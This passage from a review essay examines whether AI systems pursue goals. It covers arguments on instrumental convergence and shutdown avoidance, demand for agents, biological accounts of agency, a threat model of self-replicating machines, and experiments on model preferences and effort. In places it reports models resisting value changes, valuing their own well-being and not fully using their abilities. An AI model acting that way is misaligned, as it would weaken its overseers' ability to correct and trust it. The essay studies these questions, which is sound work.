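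- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, so it is seldom extreme. A certain result can be extremely good or extremely bad, and the best of several options is often an extreme one. Gallow measures this by $\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$, where P is the probability of each possible world W if the agent does A. It equals 1 for a certain result and 1/2 for an even spread over four.
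- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible results, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If its liking for each is an independent draw from one distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** This agrees with the example of the fork.

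There is no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The first bias may even work against self-improvement, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that a preference for more choices differs from a preference for survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a one-in-six risk of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing leads to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal.

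The two sides therefore agree about much of the mathematics, and differ over whether avoiding shutdown usually leaves an agent more options. It does in Turner's examples, partly because shutdown is a single outcome in them, but a real shutdown could have one outcome or several. Suppose the agent at the fork could choose, before shutting down, which of three successors would take over its work. It would then have three outcomes with shutdown and three without, and the chance of avoiding shutdown would fall from three in four to one in two.

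Other philosophers have challenged the intermediate steps of the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One candidate is raising the probability of success, but whether an action does that depends on the alternative. Getting a larger budget may make success more likely than having no budget, but less likely than starting work at once. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. That is compatible with Gallow's second bias, which is only a tendency.

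Even if instrumental convergence is right, it supports the functional reading of the forecast much better than the organisational one. A delivery robot that protects itself so that it can deliver parcels is using survival as a means to an external goal, and it would destroy itself if that got more parcels delivered.

### Demand for agents

The argument from demand concerns what developers choose to build, so it doesn't depend on what a random agent would do. It starts from the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as a route planner works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it, while an agent would also drive the car.

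1. People want results, and many results require a long series of actions under changing conditions.
2. A system that chooses and carries out these actions itself gets the results faster and more cheaply than a tool that waits for a person at each step.
3. Developers build what people will pay for, and those who refuse lose business to those who agree.
4. So developers will build systems that pursue goals, adapt and make things with less and less human help.

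Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, supports premise 2 with Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one can speed up a process by improving only part of it. If a person takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, then:

$\text{speed-up} = \dfrac{1}{h + (1-h)/k} < \dfrac{1}{h}$

When human checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the overall speed. So as machines improve, waiting for people holds them back more. People may also stop adding much to the quality of the work. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and by about 2007 victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

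Branwen also claims that agency makes a system better at learning. An adaptive medical trial, in which each step depends on the results so far, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. A learning system can likewise choose which examples to study and how long to think. Branwen adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. This argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it ignores the cost of building the agent and the harm its actions might do.

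Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also considers usefulness the strongest reason to expect systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. He gives two other reasons. Training one general planner and then adapting it may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, even if some of them don't need planning. Planning may also arise without developers intending it, for instance in a system trained only to predict text. *Tools want to become agents* describes a related possibility. If someone asks a planning tool for the best plan, that plan may be to run the tool itself as an agent, because it may be the most capable resource available.

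Premise 3 needs little defence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Sharov argues similarly from biology that an agent that can't learn loses its competitive advantage when the environment changes.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of predicting that machines will need a human ability for a task just because humans use it. Language models learned a great deal by predicting a fixed body of text that they did not choose. Developers made them into agents afterwards by adding a loop and tools. This weakens the claim that a system must act to become intelligent, though it also shows how readily developers turn a predictor into an agent.

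#### Capable systems without goals of their own

Drexler proposes an alternative called comprehensive AI services. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, including one that develops new services. Agents are among the products, but they don't drive progress. A project to design an engine, for instance, would be a set of separate tasks with limited goals, and no single system would need the goal of getting the engine built. Drexler responds to Amdahl's law by arguing that people can guide and monitor research from outside its fastest loop, approving a goal or a finished design without checking every calculation.

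Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without acting in the world. One of its uses would be to help people build still more capable AI more safely. Two of their methods are meant to keep agency from emerging:

- The training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world. The system therefore can't improve its score by changing the world to fit its answers.
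- People may restrict the system to counterfactual questions, which concern a hypothetical situation. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause a panic and so make itself true. If people ask what would happen supposing that nobody ever saw the forecast, an influential answer is no more accurate than a quiet one.

These designs are good replies to the claim that high capability requires goals, but weaker predictions of what people will build. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's job with separate systems. One proposes plans, another predicts earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems has the goal of making the company rich, but together they pursue it. Drexler agrees that the conditions for avoiding such emergent behaviour need further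 study, and that AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build. A Scientist AI would have a similar weakness, because someone could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal and have another program carry out the answer.

Demand is therefore the best of the three arguments that artificial agents will pursue goals, adapt and construct things on the functional reading. It supports the organisational reading much less, because customers want a machine to pursue their goals and have little use for one with different goals. The main exception is self-maintenance, which is valuable wherever repairs are expensive. The owner of a deep-sea robot would pay for one that replaces its own worn seals, but hardly for one that won't dive because the pressure would damage them.

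## Arguments that computers cannot be agents as organisms are

Even if customers wanted machines with goals of their own, some biologists and philosophers doubt that a computer could have any. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, calls the chance that a language model will ever achieve anything like an organism's agency "almost infinitesimally small". He points to three differences between organisms and algorithms: organisms make themselves, do not separate software from hardware, and face a large world of ill-defined problems. Only the last implies that machines will perform worse than organisms, and it has held up less well than the other two.

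### Organisms make themselves

Jaeger's account of self-making depends on the idea of a constraint, something that channels a process without changing while the process runs. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives two examples. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is still there afterwards, and blood vessels direct oxygen around the body without changing shape much. Over longer periods constraints wear out, and something has to replace them.

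In an organism, other constraints do the replacing. Closure of constraints means that each constraint in a set depends on at least one other in the set and helps to maintain at least one other. (Jaeger prefers the name organisational closure, whose history Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) trace in *Genealogies of organizational closure*.) A cell's enzymes and membrane, for example, maintain each other. The cell's internal chemistry is also part of this closure, because proteins fold into working shapes only within narrow chemical limits, which the membrane maintains by controlling what enters and leaves. A candle flame also needs a constant supply of material, but it doesn't make the wick that channels its fuel.

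A system can have closure and still depend on its surroundings. A cell has to take in food and energy, and no organism is fully self-sufficient, so a machine's need for electricity does not disqualify it. The website agent lacks closure because its work does nothing to maintain its server, which technicians look after. One could count the technicians as part of the system, along with the company that pays them partly out of what the website earns. That larger system would have closure, but the thing maintaining itself would be the company rather than the agent.

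Jaeger argues that goals arise from closure. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, which nobody assigned to it, whereas an algorithm always acts on somebody's behalf. If he is right, all the goals of present-day artificial agents are external, so none of these agents pursues goals on the organisational reading. His argument doesn't affect the functional reading, since he accepts that programs can have purposes and can choose between tasks without a person's help.

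He also argues that a language model can't set its own goals because its developers programmed it to complete text. This argument is weaker than the one from closure, because the process that shaped a system doesn't determine what it will pursue. For example, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but many of those descendants use contraception.

Jaeger thinks programmers can at least simulate closure. The mathematician John von Neumann designed patterns that copy themselves on a grid of cells following simple rules, and some programs rewrite their own rules. Jaeger doubts that such a simulation would be alive, partly because of mathematical arguments by the biologist Robert Rosen that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. A simpler reason for doubt is that a simulated cell makes a simulated membrane but does nothing to maintain the real computer that runs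 the simulation.

### Hardware and software

Engineers deliberately keep programs separate from the machines that run them. Modern computers follow the design of Alan Turing's imaginary machine of 1936, in which a head reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The table can itself be written on the tape, so one machine can run any program.

A cell has no such separation. Genes work partly as symbols, since each triplet stands for an amino acid. But a chain of amino acids must fold to become a working protein, and the genes don't encode the folding, which depends on physics and on the condition of the whole cell. The folded proteins then read and copy the genes. For Turing's machine to work like this, the symbols on the tape would have to build the head that reads them.

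If this difference matters as much as Jaeger thinks, a program could become an agent only by producing its own hardware to its own specifications. He sees three obstacles. Nobody knows what kind of computer architecture would give a system its own goals. Engineers would also need a form of computing that stays general without separating software from hardware, and materials far easier to reconfigure than any that exist. Some chips already let software rearrange their circuits, but only within limits set by their makers. Jaeger thinks that putting a program into a robot does not solve the problem, because people still supply the sensors and motors.

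This is a good argument about construction on the organisational reading. It has little bearing on the functional reading, because a robot sees as well with a bought camera as with one it grew. The separation even lets the website agent's owner store it, erase it and reload it a year later without harming it, which nobody can do with an organism. This is also why the agent has so little at stake.

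### Large and small worlds

Jaeger borrows the distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem is well defined. It has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible routes between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an agent has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it.

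Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this. To limit its search, the algorithm would first have to determine what is relevant. That takes another search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Organisms avoid the regress because some things matter to their survival. Bacteria, for instance, have evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

If Jaeger is right, machines should do badly at tasks that nobody has defined exactly, such as using everyday common sense or seeing a problem in a new way. This prediction does bear on the functional reading. Jaeger accepts that algorithms beat people at well-defined tasks, including strategic games and long mathematical proofs, so success at those does not count against his argument.

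Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Jaeger that language models are not agents. But they point out that people used to think only embodied minds could manage open conversation and common sense, and that language models have ended what they call a "cease-fire between minds and machines". Models have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be particularly hard for them.

Jaeger could answer that a language model still operates in a small world, because predicting the next piece of text is an exactly defined task. But a system can work by exactly defined steps and still deal with a vaguely defined problem. If the operator complains that the website "feels slow", the agent can ask which pages are slow, measure how long they take to load and settle on a likely cause.

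The regress also does not stop a system that uses what it has learned to guess what is relevant, without proving the guess right. The bacterium does not prove what is relevant either. Evolution gave it fixed responses to certain chemicals, and these responses can be wrong. *E. coli*, for example, will swim towards an artificial sweetener that does not feed it.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that some behaviour of organisms is beyond any algorithm. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Its uses depend on who is holding it and what they want, both of which keep changing. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since knowing that a screwdriver turns screws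 does not tell you that it will hold a door open. So nobody can list all its uses in advance.

Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works with the objects, properties and operations that its makers defined, explicitly or implicitly. It can find new combinations of these, as a child can with toy bricks. But a child with scissors and sticky tape can also make pieces that fit together in ways the manufacturer never planned, which an algorithm can't do. They conclude that organisms, unlike algorithms, can discover new uses for things.

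It is plausible that every list of uses leaves some use out, but it doesn't follow that there is some use every learning system must miss. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Organisms don't find all the uses of a screwdriver either. Roli and colleagues have no example of a use that an organism can find and no algorithm can, and they would need one to show that algorithms are at a disadvantage.

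A robot does not need a list of uses in any case. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints. Ten times a second, each joint can turn one way, turn the other way or stay still. Everything the arm can do with a screwdriver in ten seconds is then one of

$3^{7 \times 100} = 3^{700} \approx 10^{334}$

sequences of commands. If the arm is physically able to wedge the door, at least one of these sequences does it, even if the programmer never thought of doors. A program could hit on that sequence by chance, and a camera could confirm that the door was staying open. The trouble is that no machine could try more than a minute fraction of the sequences.

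Roli and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block has hard, sharp corners and can move to the left. But it cannot tell that the corners bring it closer to its goal and the movement does not. When a solution takes several such steps, the robot can succeed only by luck.

The argument is now about how long a search takes, and learning shortens searches. A robot that has already seen eggs and flowerpots break on hard edges will try the corners of the engine block first. Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and answer that whatever a learning system discovers was already implicit in its training data and in the measure of success its designers chose, so the discovery is not really new. By that standard no experiment could count against them, because they could call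 anything a machine found "implicit". The standard would also rule out most human inventions, since even the first person to wedge a door with a screwdriver had years of experience with doors, sticks and wedges.

They extend the argument to mathematics, where they think discovery requires insights no algorithm could supply. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, so either algorithms can supply such insights or discovery does not always require them.

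The argument about uses rests on a simpler one, that an algorithm can't want anything and so nothing is relevant to it. Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody may be able to tell real agency from a good imitation by observation. They reply that their theory explains more than its rival because it accounts for both how organisms repair and maintain themselves and how they pursue goals. That is a fair defence of the organisational reading, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail to wedge the door.

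### Borrowed purposes

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, quoted in Hoffmeyer's *The Natural History of Intentionality*, attributes the purposes of machines to "a kind of teleological parasitism on human teleology" (teleology is directedness towards an end). On this view, machines' goals really belong to people. A corkscrew is for opening bottles only because people want to drink what is in them, whereas a heart would pump blood for the body's benefit even if nobody had ever thought about hearts.

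In *A biosemiotic note on organisms, animals, machines, cyborgs*, the biosemiotician Claus Emmeche considers robots only "quasi-autonomous" because they depend on human society. He distinguishes organisms, which maintain and reproduce themselves, from animals, which also feel, and places people and their machines together at a higher level of sign use. A robot gets its place at that level from the society that built it, without first having the capacities of a bacterium, and greater intelligence would not make it less dependent on that society.

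Barandiaran and Almendros apply a similar idea to language models. They distinguish an operation, which an outside observer interprets as leading to some end, from an action, which the agent itself defines. Translating a letter is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does. They describe ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They find it hard even to say whether the agent would be the text that passes through ChatGPT, the weights that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

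In their account, a model borrows purposes in two steps. It learns from text whose writers had purposes, and then, if it writes out a plan before acting, the plan shapes what it does next. This describes the website agent well. But requiring that an agent's goals not be borrowed is too strict a test of whether they are its own, since children borrow many of their purposes from their parents, and Sharov regards even instinct as programming by ancestors. Perhaps a goal is an agent's own if the agent now depends on pursuing it, wherever the goal came from.

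### What self-maintenance requires

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, develop that idea from an example by the philosopher Hans Jonas. A torpedo that steers towards its target exists whether or not its mechanism is running, whereas an organism exists only as long as it stays active. Froese and Ziemke call the organism's way of existing "being by doing" and argue that a machine without it has nothing to be concerned about. Like Yin and Wu, they hold that a programmer can't create a concern just by labelling a robot's inputs "hunger" and "thirst".

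They set two requirements but do not claim that meeting both is sufficient. One is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system must be a network of processes that sustain one another and would otherwise run down, as in Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. This gives the system a stake in what happens, but only a crude one, because every event either destroys it or doesn't.

The other requirement is adaptivity, which they take from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. An adaptive system notices when it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and it turns back in time. If *d* is its distance from that limit, then when *d* is small and shrinking, the system must act so that

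$\dfrac{dd}{dt} \geq 0 \quad \text{before } d = 0$

A system that can do this can treat events as better or worse for it, and not only as fatal or harmless.

Adaptivity is fairly easy to imitate, but Froese and Ziemke argue that the limits a system has to stay within must come from what it needs in order to exist. They discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving without falling off a table. Its designer could just as well add a rule that it must stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then count as failure, but it would make no difference to the robot.

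Constitutive autonomy is much harder to engineer, and has been called the "hard problem" of enactive AI. Engineers can't assemble such a system from parts, because it has to produce itself. Artificial evolution doesn't help either, since it needs individuals to select from and a designer has to specify those first. Engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself. Such an agent could be unusually robust, because it would protect its whole organisation, including the mechanisms that do the protecting.

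Froese and Ziemke allow that the right kind of organisation need not be chemical, and that nervous systems and even social systems may have it. They also admit in a footnote that the link between metabolism and a meaningful point of view is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. So the claim that nothing matters to a machine is part of a theory rather than an observation.

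Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a different threshold for agency, which requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its environment, on the range of things it can do, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and must in turn change these influences. They judge that the language models of 2024 fall short, but think that combining existing agent software with specialised modules might produce an agent. Single-celled organisms, Jaeger's standard example of agents, also fall short of this threshold because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what they have learned as individuals.

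### Does an agent need a metabolism?

Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, objects to the argument that agency requires metabolism, so robots cannot be agents. She argues that it relies on an inference from what agency has been so far to what it could be, and that neither evidence nor the concept of agency justifies this inference. The sample is poor because all known life shares a common ancestry. Every organism that biologists have studied has a metabolism, but these millions of species are closer to one case than to millions of independent ones. Someone in 1800 could have argued on similar grounds that heavier-than-air flight requires flapping wings.

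Defenders of the requirement can answer that they have more than a correlation, because metabolism explains why anything matters to a cell. But that doesn't show that concern can arise only through metabolism. Meincke's objection is a good one against the claim that machines can never be agents, but it is much weaker against the claim that existing robots aren't. She agrees that the critics have identified important differences between those robots and organisms.

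Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, looks for a way to build the missing feature. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states that are compatible with its continued self-maintenance. It does not involve self-awareness. To show what current machines lack, he imagines one that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid a dog that is about to damage it. He identifies three features as necessary for self-concern in living things, though not sufficient:

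- The system controls its exchange of energy with the environment. It seeks out resources and directs how it uses them.
- The parts of its body that meet the outside world carry information about its internal state as well as about its surroundings.
- Its parts form a hierarchy and share a fate to some degree, as heart cells do with the body whose blood they pump.

Sims does not think that a machine must literally be alive. Processes that do similar work to those of living things may be enough.

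Suppose an engineer builds a warehouse robot whose learned skills exist only in a memory that needs constant power, so that it loses them permanently if the battery runs flat. The robot interrupts its deliveries to recharge, and it learns which chargers are reliable. Unlike Jonas's torpedo, it manages its energy and has something to lose. But its wheels and motors would survive the loss of its memory, and it makes none of its own parts. An engineer can easily make a machine vulnerable, but it is much harder to make its parts depend on one another as the parts of a cell do. The owner would probably also back up the memory, and then a flat battery would no longer erase the robot's skills for good.

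Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, propose a broader programme of borrowing from biology. They recommend five design principles:

- autonomy at many scales, so that parts solve problems of their own
- growth through active components that assemble themselves
- continuous reconstruction of the system's abilities
- use of the body's physical properties and limits
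- signalling throughout the system, so that the parts can organise themselves and goals of the whole can guide them

Some of their examples come from experiments on animals. Experimenters produced tadpoles with eyes on their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord rather than directly to the brain, yet the tadpoles could learn from what they saw. Flatworms in a barium solution lose their heads and then grow new ones that can function in barium, although nothing in their history prepared them for it. Eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent round on itself to form the same tube.

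Computers have nothing comparable. If somebody moves a camera to the back of a robot, the robot may learn to use it there, but the cable won't grow to reach it. The animals are good evidence that living parts cope with changes nobody prepared them for, but much weaker evidence that a machine built on the same principles would. Somebody would have to build the machine to find out. Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology.

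Pezzulo and Levin measure progress by a system's "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. This measure fits the functional reading because it doesn't depend on whose goal it is. If an operator asked a language-model agent to plan for the same food prices, its goal would be very large but entirely external. Continuous reconstruction is the closest of the five principles to the organisational reading, provided that the system would fall apart if the reconstruction stopped.

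### Dangerous without being intelligent

If engineers did build machines that cared about their own survival, the machines might be dangerous. Roli and colleagues warn that a system able to choose its own goals would not share people's interests and might be uncontrollable. Jaeger thinks such a system is so unlikely that he would rather people worried about the harm ordinary AI tools can do.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*, 2025), Hossaini starts from much the same biology as Jaeger but is more alarmed. Evolution produced agency long before intelligence, and bacteria and zebra mussels spread destructively without much intelligence. Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. If such a machine could also make its own replacements, it could do widespread harm without being clever. He calls machines that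 seek energy and reproduce "biodigital agents" and thinks they could become invasive and unpredictable even if they were far from superintelligent.

His remedies are physical. Engineering standards would forbid autonomous systems to take energy directly from their environment. Auditors would look for unexplained energy use in digital systems, and a search programme would monitor the internet for strange patterns of activity. Methods from epidemiology would help contain anything they found.

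Hossaini is right that harm doesn't require intelligence, but he gives no estimate of how likely biodigital agents are, and no evidence supports his suggestion that they may already inhabit computer networks. The difficulties Jaeger describes also make self-building hardware a distant prospect. Software that copies itself onto existing computers is much easier to imagine. A ban on harvesting energy would not affect such software, because other people would be paying for its electricity, but the ban could outlaw a solar-powered autonomous weather buoy.

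Energy audits would have trouble detecting small numbers of stray agents. If one agent used a kilowatt in a data centre that drew 100 megawatts, it would account for one part in 100,000 of the total, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from the effect of an ordinary change in the weather. A thousand such agents would still use only 1% of the power.

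## Experiments on whether AI systems pursue goals

Experimenters can test whether an AI system pursues goals without first settling whether agency requires a metabolism. They can give the system a goal, or let it choose between tasks, and record what it does. To compare the results, they need a numerical measure of how goal-directed the behaviour is.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Levin and Resnik treat attributing a goal to a system as a bet that doing so will help people predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn a similar idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett into a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They compare how accurately they can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some degree of skill, and by assuming that it acts at random. The more accurate the first prediction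 is relative to the second, the higher the system's MEG for that goal.

A utility function U describes the goal by giving each outcome a number. The system's policy, π, may involve chance. For a single decision between *n* actions, the measure is:

$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a|s) - \log \dfrac{1}{n}\right], \quad \pi_\beta(a|s) = \dfrac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$

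Here U(s,a) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*, and β is the skill of an imagined agent that pursues the goal. At β = 0 this agent acts at random, and as β rises it picks the best action more reliably. π<sub>β</sub> is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so using it requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and skill. The observer uses whichever β gives the best prediction.

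Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. It runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from an imagined mouse that also succeeds 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2. With natural logarithms, this gives:

$\text{MEG} = 0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$

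A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally far from random. Scores add up across decisions, so a mouse that faces ten such choices and gets 80% of them right scores 1.9, nearly three times as much as a perfect mouse with one choice. Scores are therefore comparable only between tasks of similar size.

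The measure also has to be calculated for a particular goal. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for wanting cheese, but it scores the full 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. An observer who invented a goal after seeing the behaviour could therefore call any fixed habit perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a set of candidates, but the result then depends on which goals are in the set.

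The same behaviour may also serve several different goals. A mouse that wants the smell of cheese behaves like one that wants cheese, as long as the two go together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns for a similar reason that good performance is an increasingly weak sign that a system has the goals its developers intended. MEG belongs to the functional reading, since a thermostat would score well on it. It also cannot distinguish an external goal from the system's own.

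### What models choose when nobody sets a goal

Experimenters have to look at a system's choices to find goals that no user has set. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 20 language models about 2,500 choices between two tasks and required the model to start on the one it chose. This gives better evidence than a survey, because a model can't express a preference for hard work and then avoid it.

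In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, for example 40 items or 80. Half the tasks were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and half were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When the outputs were the same length, models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. The gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this preference tedium aversion, and point out that AI companies have no obvious reason to train it into their products, since people buy them to do tedious work.

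A less lifelike explanation is that the models were avoiding mistakes, which are easy to make when converting Roman numerals but hardly possible when writing metaphors. A model that gets 99.5% of conversions right would finish a list of 80 without an error 67% of the time, but a list of 160 only 45% of the time. If training had taught it to avoid errors, it would choose the shorter list even if it didn't dislike tedium.

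The second experiment tested which questions models prefer. The researchers let models write freely, then had an AI system come up with 20 questions that such texts would answer. They mixed these "leisure" questions with 180 real ones from the website Quora. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions. All 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements, requests for recommendations, and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. But an AI system wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Repeating the experiment after having an AI system rewrite the real questions would show how much of the preference was about style.

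A third experiment used samples of professional work, and the models favoured technical jobs over real estate. The researchers also told the models they had free time. When the models could only write, their essays were very similar, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". With a computer and web access, the models did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

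These results are relevant to whether AI systems have their own goals, at least in the weak sense of goals that no user supplied. Wang and colleagues could not test where the preferences came from, because they had no access to the models as they were before the later stages of training. A preference is also less than a goal. The experiments gave a model that picked metaphors over Roman numerals no chance to make sure that it would get more metaphors later.

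#### Do the choices fit together?

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea is not pursuing any one of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' choices are more consistent than this. They asked models to choose between imaginary outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and tried to fit one utility function to all the answers. In the kind of model they used, the utility of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ<sub>x</sub> with variance σ<sub>x</sub>², and:

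$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\dfrac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are one unit apart and each variance is 1/2, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The same averages have to fit every pair, so cyclic choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fit badly.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that models were developing value systems of their own. According to a summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), some models valued their own well-being above that of people in some contexts, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models made fewer circular choices, but for professional tasks the trend largely disappeared once they excluded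 models that tended to choose options by position on the page.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that a utility function fitted to old choices proves little unless it also predicts new ones. Suppose a model prefers "the lake becomes clean enough for boating" to some unrelated outcome. It should then choose "the lake becomes clean enough to drink from" at least as often. Ajayi and colleagues made 100 ladders of this kind, each with seven rungs from worst to best. They compared every rung with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A ladder passes against a given statement if the model's rate of choosing it never falls on the way up:

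$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$

Across 16 model versions, only 59.5% of these comparisons passed on average. When the models compared two rungs directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they could rank the rungs but didn't apply the ranking consistently elsewhere. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points.

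A model fails this test if its rate dips even slightly, such as from 50% to 48%, but it passes if it always rejects the ladder, because all seven rates are then 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1%, but its rates hardly changed from rung to rung. Some of its apparent consistency may therefore arise because the rungs had little effect on its choices. Ajayi and colleagues also report that the models' choices followed the rungs well enough to predict new choices, so the models had real tendencies even where they failed the strict test.

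Both sets of results concern the models' own goals, but the models' choices had no consequences for them. The results are therefore weaker evidence than results from choices a model has to carry out.

### Effort towards a set goal

If experimenters set the goal themselves, they know what success looks like. The difficulty then is that a model may fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's actual result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities in full:

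$\text{GD} = \dfrac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full ability}} - R_{\text{random}}}$

R is the average result of choosing at random. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it reaches 16.5 cm, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures the blocks badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

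To estimate full ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings would halve that error. In one test, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, and in another, two towers of nearly equal height. In harder versions, random events sometimes changed the model's actions or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

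Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The failure was clearest in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and noted that it should probably measure them again. It then started building without doing so, although three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

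Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

This study bears on external goals. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks goals, because training may have given it another goal, such as finishing quickly or keeping its answers short. The model would then be compromising between two goals, like a tired person who wants to finish a job well but also wants to go home.

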